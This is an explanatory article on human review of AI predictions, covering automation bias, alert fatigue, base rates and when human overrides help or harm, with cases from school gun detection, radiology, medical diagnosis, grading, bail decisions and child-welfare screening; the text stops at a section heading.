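# Human oversight of AI predictions: automation complacency, alert fatigue, and what to leave to machines and to people

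## What a human reviewer is asked to do

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having a person review, supervise or approve what an AI system produces, before the output takes effect or while it does. Radiologists do this when software reads scans, and drivers do it when software steers. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, and the person is called the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the reviewer's work into monitoring the system and intervening when something looks wrong. This work matters because organisations often deploy systems they know to be imperfect, expecting someone to catch the errors.

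In Baltimore County, Maryland, school staff review alerts from Omnilert, a program that searches images from school cameras for guns. When the program finds a gun-like shape, it sends an alert. Safety staff in the district's central office then look at the image and either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, the program flagged a student at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of Doritos. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), two district officials and a police liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and at 7:23 the first patrol officer arrived. Police approached with guns drawn and detained four teenagers.

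Omnilert's own staff checked the image and passed it on, a company spokesperson said in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. The central office caught the error and cancelled the alert, but the principal, who could still act on the alert, had not seen the cancellation. The state's inspector general for education found that zooming in on the picture on a phone could hide the text message announcing it, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Gaube and colleagues write that reviewers in general need to be able both to recognize that something is wrong and to do something about it.

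### Four arrangements

The Kenwood reviewers saw only what the program flagged. Other reviewers see every case or watch a machine continuously. What reviewers are asked to look at determines which errors they can catch. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, observed that automation takes over some of people's work and also changes what they do. Most human review follows one of four arrangements.

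In the most familiar arrangement, the machine makes a suggestion and a person decides. A radiologist looks at a head scan next to a program's estimate of the probability of a bleed. A worker on a child-welfare hotline, the setting of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), sees a risk score and decides whether a report deserves follow-up. The reviewer sees every case, and usually the machine's answer too, but may not really be making the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

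In other systems, the machine acts and a person supervises. In partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. Many AI agents also work this way. These programs carry out a task over many steps, such as editing files or sending messages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking an agent's finished output is not enough because some of its actions are hard or impossible to undo, so someone has to assess what it does while it is working. Supervising is difficult because the person has to spot an error in time to correct it, for example before the car leaves its lane.

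Omnilert belongs to a different group, in which the machine raises alerts and a person responds to them. The reviewer never sees the cases where the machine raises no alert. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate while Omnilert's product was running. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the gun was not visible to the cameras running the detection software. No alert went out, so even a careful reviewer had nothing to correct.

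Finally, the machine can decide some cases itself and refer the rest to people. EDPS gives the example of a welfare-eligibility system that hands a case to an official when an applicant's income records conflict with the declared income. Computer scientists study versions of this under the names "selective prediction" and "learning to defer". The reviewer gets only the cases that the machine identifies as hard, so errors it makes with high confidence go through without review.

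Another common taxonomy sorts reviewers by their distance from the individual decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person *in* the loop, who approves each decision, from a person *on* the loop, who monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a person *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The everyday use of "in the loop" is broader and includes supervisors. Real deployments also mix the arrangements. The Kenwood alert reached its reviewers as an alarm, but it also carried a suggestion in the form of a 90% confidence rating, according to the students' legal complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has yet ruled on the complaint.

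### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A prediction here means using data to fill in missing information, such as whether a scan shows a bleed or whether a shape is a gun. When the prediction is yes-or-no, the machine can fail to flag a real case, which is called a miss, or flag a case where nothing is there, which is called a false alarm.

A hypothetical program reads 10,000 head scans, of which 100 show a bleed, so the base rate, the share of all cases that have the condition, is 1%. The program flags 90 of the 100 bleeds and misses ten. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, is 90%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clear scans, so its specificity, the share of clear cases it does not flag, is 95%. The radiologist has to review 585 alerts, of which 90 are true. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is therefore about 15%, and most of the alerts the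 radiologist reviews each day are false.

With sensitivity s, specificity p and base rate b, the general expression is:

positive predictive value = s·b / (s·b + (1 − p)·(1 − b))

In an emergency department where 10% of scans show a bleed, the same program, unchanged, raises 900 true alerts and 450 false ones, so its positive predictive value rises to 67%. A vendor can therefore truthfully quote high sensitivity and specificity, while reviewers can still spend most of their time dismissing false alarms.

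School shootings are far rarer than bleeds in an emergency department. The inspector general found that Baltimore County's system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required alerting the police, according to The Banner. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes this as 99% false positives. That slightly overstates the finding, since the system could correctly detect a security officer's gun without anyone needing to call the police. A reviewer there learns from experience that the next alert almost certainly won't require the police. The alert counts also don't measure the system's sensitivity, which depends on how many guns passed the cameras unflagged.

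The Kenwood alert had a confidence score of 90%. A machine's scores are calibrated when they match how often it is right, so nine in ten alerts marked 90% should be guns. One false alarm at 90% doesn't show that the scores are miscalibrated, because one in ten should be false. Testing calibration at that score would require counting how many of all the alerts marked 90% were correct. Even calibrated scores may not help with individual decisions. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which day to take an umbrella.

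Human review adds another step that can fail. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on American food-assistance payments, models the steps separately. Its baseline assumes that the AI flags 80% of the payment errors it could detect, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that the human reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors flagged. Under these assumptions, only 64% of the detectable errors are fixed (80% of 80%), and one flag in five sends the reviewer looking for an error that does not exist.

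### When review helps and when it harms

Suppose a machine answers every case, and a reviewer can accept or overturn each answer. The machine's error rate is e. The reviewer corrects a share c of the machine's wrong answers and mistakenly overturns a share r of its right ones.

Without review, the share of right answers is 1 − e. Review adds e·c, the errors put right, and takes away (1 − e)·r, the right answers spoiled. The net gain per case is therefore:

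e·c − (1 − e)·r

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the *opportunity* as the share of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong, and the *risk* as the share where the human is wrong and the AI is right. When the reviewer's answer is final, the opportunity is e·c and the risk is (1 − e)·r.

If a machine with a 5% error rate handles 1,000 cases, it gets 50 wrong and 950 right. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors fixes 20. If the same reviewer overturns 1% of the correct answers, that introduces 9.5 new errors, leaving a net gain of 10.5 correct answers. At 3%, the reviewer introduces 28.5 errors, more than the 20 fixed. The break-even rate for overturning correct answers is 20 divided by 950, or about 2.1%.

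This limit is tight because the machine is right so often. With 19 correct answers for every wrong one, the reviewer's catch rate has to be more than 19 times their rate of false correction, and that ratio rises as the machine gets more accurate. In the table, the catch rate stays at 40%, and the last column shows results for a reviewer who also wrongly overturns 2% of correct answers.

| Machine's error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors fixed | Break-even rate of wrong overturning | Net gain if the reviewer overturns 2% |
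|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 10% | +64 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% | +1 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% | −16 |

The same reviewer, working in the same way, goes from very useful to harmful as the software improves. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that developers often build these systems to do better than imperfect human experts, who then end up overseeing them.

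The formula gives every mistake equal weight, but mistakes are rarely equally bad. If correcting one machine error is worth as much as avoiding ten wrongly overturned answers, the limit in the 5% example rises from 2.1% to 21%, and even a reviewer who overturns correct answers fairly often is worth having. Choosing these weights takes judgement, meaning a decision about how good or bad each outcome would be, and they can't be derived from predictions, however accurate.

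The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes it in an example where a reviewer receives a short financial brief with nine figures. Looking up one figure takes 3 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking all nine takes 27 minutes, so a full check saves time on average only when the chance that the brief contains an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. This assumes a full check always finds the error. If it found the error only 40% of the time, the threshold would rise to 11.25%.

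### Why the reviewer's errors must differ from the machine's

A reviewer can correct the machine only where the reviewer is right and the machine is wrong. If a person and a program read the same 1,000 scans and get the same 50 wrong, the person will confirm all of the program's errors in good faith. The catch rate c is then zero, and the money spent on the review is wasted.

If instead their errors are independent, meaning the person is equally likely to get a scan wrong whether or not the program does, both are wrong on an average of only 2.5 scans per 1,000 (5% of 5%). Only one of them is right on another 95, split evenly between the person and the program. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore be right on 997.5 scans. If half of the errors were shared, that person would be right on at most 975.

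Shi and colleagues express this as the covariance of the two sets of errors, which is the share of cases that the reviewer and the machine both get wrong, minus the share they would both get wrong if their errors were independent. If the accuracy of each is fixed, any increase in this covariance reduces the opportunity and the risk by the same amount. Knowing that a reviewer is as accurate as the machine is therefore not enough to tell whether the review has any value.

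To improve on the program, a reviewer must make different errors from it and also overrule it selectively, when there is good reason to think a given answer is wrong. In the independent case, a reviewer who always substitutes their own answer corrects 47.5 of the program's errors and introduces 47.5 new ones, so the total doesn't change. A reviewer who overrules selectively can improve on the program even if they are less accurate than it is. Someone who reads only 80% of scans correctly, with independent errors, would be right on 40 of the program's 50 mistakes. They would also be wrong on 190 of the scans it got right, so they need to recognize when to leave its answer alone. Gaube and colleagues use the word "synergy" only for the most demanding result, in which person and machine together do better than either would alone.

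A human reviewer may make the same mistakes as the program, because both often look at the same evidence, such as a blurred picture. Omnilert's staff passed on an image that the spokesperson told CBS News closely resembled a gun. Something similar seems to have happened in Florida, where the company ZeroEyes has human analysts confirm its gun alerts before anyone calls a school. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, notes that this extra check apparently failed. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the errors of people and language models are also positively correlated in forecasting.

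It helps a reviewer to have information that the machine lacks. The hotline workers in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* had sources besides the score, and they were more likely to override it when it was badly miscalculated. A reviewer without such a source can still become more confident because the machine agrees with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake as "correlation neglect", in which the person treats the machine's view as entirely new evidence and so counts twice the part they already had.

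A reviewer who would otherwise make different errors from the machine can also start making the same ones after seeing its answer. Automation bias and automation complacency both have this effect. Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's suggestion, or treating its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary. Automation complacency is watching an automated system less closely than its possible failures warrant. Both lower c in the cases the machine gets wrong, which are the only cases where c matters.

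## Automation bias: following a wrong suggestion

Accepting a wrong answer counts as automation bias only if the reviewer could have known it was wrong. If a program misses a bleed that is too faint for anyone to see on the scan, a radiologist who agrees with it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when the program marks a bleed on a normal scan and the radiologist reports it without checking the image properly. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the program doesn't mark a visible bleed and the radiologist files the scan as normal.

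Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define the term more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Identifying the bias under that definition requires first deciding how much reliance would be right, and following a machine that is usually right can be sensible even when it leads to a mistake. Counting errors is simpler, because an experimenter only has to show people a wrong suggestion alongside evidence that contradicts it and record which they follow.

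### The flight simulator experiments

In the classic experiment of this kind, from aviation psychology, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol inside a moving circle while pressing the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events over eight trials. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could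 check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). (The report's discussion section gives the first group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average implies 59%.) Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions. Only one student resisted all six, and almost a quarter followed every one.

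Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave more correct responses than those without it (88.7 against 83.7). The published abstract nonetheless states that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, and Aviation Today (2000) treated the results as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. Subtraction shows that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If these differences per event stayed the same, the aid's overall benefit would disappear once it failed on about 20% of events.

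### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a grade that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten grades were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

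*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers graded correctly:

| Reader's experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is the catch rate c from the previous section. Readers also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. If the rates in the table held over the last 40 mammograms, the very experienced readers would have graded about 71% of them correctly, and the other two groups about 64% and 62%. Accepting every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, so two of the three groups would have done better by doing that.

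That high share of planted errors increases the overall loss of accuracy, but it may also have helped readers catch the errors. If the program were wrong only 2% of the time, the same inexperienced readers' accuracy would fall by about one percentage point, from 79.7% to 78.5%. This calculation assumes that they would still catch a fifth of the errors. They might catch fewer, because they would see absurd grades less often and so have less reason to doubt the program and less practice at doing so. The experiment can't show which of these effects would matter more in a clinic.

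The study also had no readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging noted in its coverage, so the gap between the two columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. A radiologist working without AI would presumably have scored somewhere in between, but nobody knows where.

### Doctors and a chatbot

Newer trials use language models, which give advice in fluent prose instead of a grade or a warning light. *Augmentation or erosion?* says this plausibly makes automation bias more likely, because the writing can sound more certain than is justified, but found no study that had tested this directly.

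In a trial that ran from June to August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial is described in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Half the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half had access to recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and everyone could also use conventional reference sources.

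Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with corrupted advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with sound advice was right about the most likely diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

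These averages probably understate the effect of each bad recommendation. Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases, so if the whole difference arose on the other three, the planted errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points for diagnostic reasoning and about 37 for the leading diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include doctors who apparently never looked at the bad advice.

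The trial was small, with 22 people in each group. Its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled participants, six more than the preprint. Like the mammography study, it had no group working without AI, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect help that the second group didn't receive. Some of those doctors might have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less here because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A better model would make fewer errors, though the remaining ones could be harder to spot than those planted by researchers.

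*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians, who again worked through six cases with three wrong suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports signs of over-reliance when an AI made suggestions while the doctor was still asking questions in a simulated consultation. It also cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. Those doctors seem to have made the opposite mistake of not using good advice.

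### Teachers and an AI label

None of these experiments shows whether it matters that the suggestion comes from a machine, since people also follow wrong suggestions from colleagues. To test whether the source matters, an experimenter has to keep the suggestion the same and change only its stated source.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a proposed score of 5 out of 10 and entered the score they thought it deserved. A random half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the 5, and the rest read that an AI grading system had. The researchers also varied whether the proposed score was too harsh, for a student who had four of five answers right and deserved 8, or too lenient, for a student who had one right and deserved 2. A list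 next to the work marked every answer as correct or incorrect, so finding the fair score took no expertise.

The study measured how far each teacher's score was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of about 1.4 points when the score came from a colleague and 1.6 when it came from an AI. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger gap under the AI label, applies only to this version. The raw averages differ by about 14%. The 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, and puts the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50).

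In the lenient version, the AI label made no detectable difference. Teachers were off by 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from −0.63 to 0.41, wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. Goulas and colleagues found better evidence that direction matters when they analyzed both versions together. The label's effect differed significantly between the two.

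The label also accounted for only a small part of the error. Teachers who thought they were checking a colleague still left, on average, almost half of a three-point error in place in the harsh version and nearly two-thirds in the lenient one, even though they had a list of which answers were right. The label's effect of 0.30 points was in addition to this. The incentives were weak, since each teacher graded one invented exercise in return for a €0.50 donation to charity, and a teacher with a real student might check more carefully. But a real exercise would also be harder to check, because it wouldn't come with such a list.

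### Why people go along

Researchers have proposed several explanations for automation bias. The simplest is that checking takes effort, and accepting a suggestion lets people skip it. People may also defer to the machine as an authority. A third possibility is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards the first number or answer they see, whatever its source. People may also feel that the machine shares responsibility for the decision, and so try less hard than they would alone, as members of a group often do.

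These explanations lead to different predictions. If people are saving effort, they should fail to look at the contrary evidence, and the bias should disappear when somebody shows them that evidence. If they are deferring to authority, they should see the evidence but discount it.

Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane with a damaged engine. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Skitka told the students how reliable each source was, varying the combinations, and asked them which engine they would shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. The averages were −0.01 in a scenario about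 a car and 0.04 in one about a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than weighing them and rejecting them.

Eye-tracking evidence from radiology fits that account. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Readers also looked less often and more briefly at those cases, so they probably missed the evidence of cancer rather than seeing it and discounting it.

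The effort explanation doesn't fully fit the simulator results. Students with the aid rated the task just as difficult as those without it, reported trying equally hard, and did no better at the joystick task. If they saved any effort on the gauges, they didn't notice it or use it for anything else that the experiment measured.

It also can't explain the behaviour of the Greek teachers, who had the evidence on the page. Anchoring explains it more easily, because the wrong score seems to have pulled them towards it under both labels. The evidence for anchoring is still incomplete, because every teacher saw a proposed score. The experiment therefore doesn't show what they would have given without one, and some may have thought that 8 was generous or 2 was harsh.

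Authority could still explain the extra 0.30 points in the harsh version. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to the teachers' view of the AI as competent. In their statistical model, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%; the two overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it for its greater competence. Teachers also answered these questions after grading, so they may have been justifying a score they had already given. The reason for the label's effect in the harsh version is therefore still unclear.

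The students in the simulator estimated afterwards that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Evidently, people can follow a wrong suggestion even when they believe the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) similarly found that even among participants who got no warning, 81.6% reported having noticed errors in the AI's results.

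The evidence for diffused responsibility is mostly correlational. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds, as did students who believed that the aid made them more accurate. The correlations across these measures were between 0.44 and 0.66. However, students who had followed the aid all session might well report these beliefs afterwards, whatever had originally led them to follow it.

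A second experiment in Skitka's report bears more directly on responsibility. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members had to monitor the instruments. The pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. Each partner may have relied on the other, or both on the machine. The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through at the same time, which could also explain the result.

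A preference for acting, whether or not a machine recommends it, could also explain some of the commission errors in the simulator. Wrong instructions there called for an action, while the gauges often implied that none was needed. In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and about as strongly towards the gauges when they implied one (−0.38). This preference can't explain the mammography results, because a radiologist has to choose a grade either way.

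The evidence supports a mixture of explanations for automation bias. People often don't check a suggestion when doing so means looking somewhere else. Even with the evidence already in view, they can fail to correct a wrong suggestion fully, and labeling it as a machine's sometimes makes this effect slightly stronger. No experiment described here compared all of these explanations in the same task.

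### Whether expertise and training protect

Experience gave partial protection in the mammography study. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, but still went wrong on more than half. Skitka's report mentions a parallel simulator study in which the bias persisted among two-person crews of pilots.

Among the Greek teachers, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. This may be because they all had the answer on the page, so extra skill would have helped them little. Reading a mammogram, by contrast, takes skill, and a better reader is more likely to have an independent answer to compare with the machine's.

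Both groups in the physician trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. It does show that doctors who had recently studied how to evaluate a chatbot's output still did much worse when that output was wrong. Doctors can learn from a general course that language models make mistakes, but they still have to work out which of the six recommendations in front of them is wrong.

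Skitka's second experiment compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others that they *must*. A third group also learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. The third group followed significantly fewer than the other two, and about a third fewer than the first. The first two groups did not differ significantly, so telling students they must check had no reliable effect.

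None of the training reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that trained people treat a suggestion as a cue to check, and they have no such cue when the system makes no suggestion.

Familiarity with technology didn't help the teachers. In the harsh version, Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who rated their technological skills highly, those under 51 and those with postgraduate degrees. They found no significant effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree or those less confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain, but the results give no reason to think that a school would get better checking from its keenest users of AI.

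## Overriding a correct prediction

Reviewers also reject correct suggestions, and r in the formula for the value of review is the rate at which they do so. Under-response means giving a machine's prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants. One possible cause is algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues' (2015) term for the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than the alternative.

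*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews early experiments in which people forecast outcomes such as students' performance on an MBA programme. Some preferred human judgement despite clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate, and people relied on the algorithm less after seeing it repeat a mistake. Giving them some control over its output made them more willing to use it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a finding that people penalise machine experts more heavily than human ones for identical error rates, but describes the wider evidence on whether it matters if the source is human or machine as unsettled.

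### Danish doctors and an unfamiliar tool

Doctors can give too little weight to a tool's results even if they have never seen it make a mistake. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians in late 2025. Each read six invented cases of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of a bacterial infection, received a positive or negative test result, and estimated again. Some physicians got results from a urine dipstick, a quick test they use routinely, and the others from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records. Both groups read that their test had 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity.

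Dipstick results moved the physicians' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. AI results moved them by 7.6 points less, or 41% less. Much of the gap came from physicians who mostly ignored the AI. In the AI group, 34.1% changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group.

By Bayes' rule, with these accuracy figures, a positive result should double the odds of infection and a negative one should cut them to a third. A physician who starts at 50% should move to 67% after a positive result or 25% after a negative one. Under the study's estimates, the average physician starting at 50% would move to about 68% or 23% after a dipstick result, and to about 65% or 35% after an AI result. The physicians under-responded mainly to negative AI results. This also affected treatment, making them 15 percentage points less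 likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but have no such rule for a new tool. Doctors who ignored the AI tended to write that they distrusted it or couldn't see how it worked, while those who used it tended to say it drew on more data than they had. Nobody mentioned legal liability, but malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark, so doctors elsewhere might answer differently.

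The experiment compared a new tool with a familiar one, so it can't separate distrust of AI from distrust of anything new. Some of the caution may also have been reasonable, because the tool used patients' diagnoses and prescriptions, some of which the physicians had already read in the case descriptions, and a careful reasoner would not count that information twice. The results come from a discussion paper that has not yet been peer reviewed.

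### Radiologists with a more accurate program

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities for each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its answers.

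When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own estimates were 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy did not significantly improve on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. The AI's help improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues model how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence, using the logarithm of the odds that the condition is present:

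log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner gives full weight to the AI's prediction (b = 1) and to their own reading (d = 1), and counts only what the AI adds to that reading. In the model that best fits the data, d is close to 1 but b is lower, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

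Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect, giving the AI too little weight, cannot by itself make the AI's help harmful, because the person still adjusts in the right direction. The help can become harmful when people count shared evidence twice, because they can then adjust too far and change a correct decision.

The five specialists can be wrong, since most of these conditions have no definitive test, but the results held under several other ways of setting the standard. The program dates from 2019, but more recent work still finds that people respond too little to AI predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that participants in a new experiment also held on to their initial assessments, although the AI was often more accurate.

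*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studies radiologists in clinical practice who used AI to check scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. They accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. Follow-up imaging was more likely to confirm their judgment when they overrode a negative result and diagnosed an embolism than when they rejected a positive one. This suggests the correct predictions they overrode were more often positive. Disagreement with the AI fell sharply over time before levelling off. The radiologists may have learned when to trust it, or they may have developed automation bias.

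### Judges who override bail scores

American bail judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, often with an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where the algorithm also recommended release or detention and judges could override it. The decisions they studied date from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

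Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues address this by comparing strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants on average because cases reach them more or less at random. The researchers use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did. Keeping that share fixed separates poor prediction from a preference for releasing more people.

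On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose which recommendations to override no better than chance.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the other judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on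 release. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about causes suggestive.

The comparison assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, which is their legal aim. A judge who released a father so that he could look after his children would count as a poor predictor. The results were similar for different definitions of misconduct and different groups of defendants, so other aims probably don't explain most of the gap. A ban on overrides would reduce misconduct in most of these courtrooms but increase it in a tenth of them. A judge's age or experience would not help a court identify those courtrooms.

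### Screeners who caught a faulty score

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers screen calls with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the score in August 2016, a fault in the database queries fed zeros into some of the calculations in place of families' real records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

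The workers' decisions matched the recalculated scores, which they had never seen, more closely than the scores on their screens. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher and around 30% when it was not. The results of the investigations supported their choices, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

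They were less consistent at correcting scores that were too high. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They did not investigate 43% of the cases where the correct score would not have triggered this requirement, compared with 34% of all cases that triggered it. Some of those decisions may have been sound, because the county did not expect workers to follow the score in every case.

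The workers still heard the call and could open the family's records, and they had experience making these decisions without a score. That gave them accurate information about what the program had got wrong. If a program reads the records correctly and still makes a bad prediction, workers can't find the error by checking the records. Because the study was retrospective, it can't show which of these advantages mattered most.

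### Following advice that fits a stereotype

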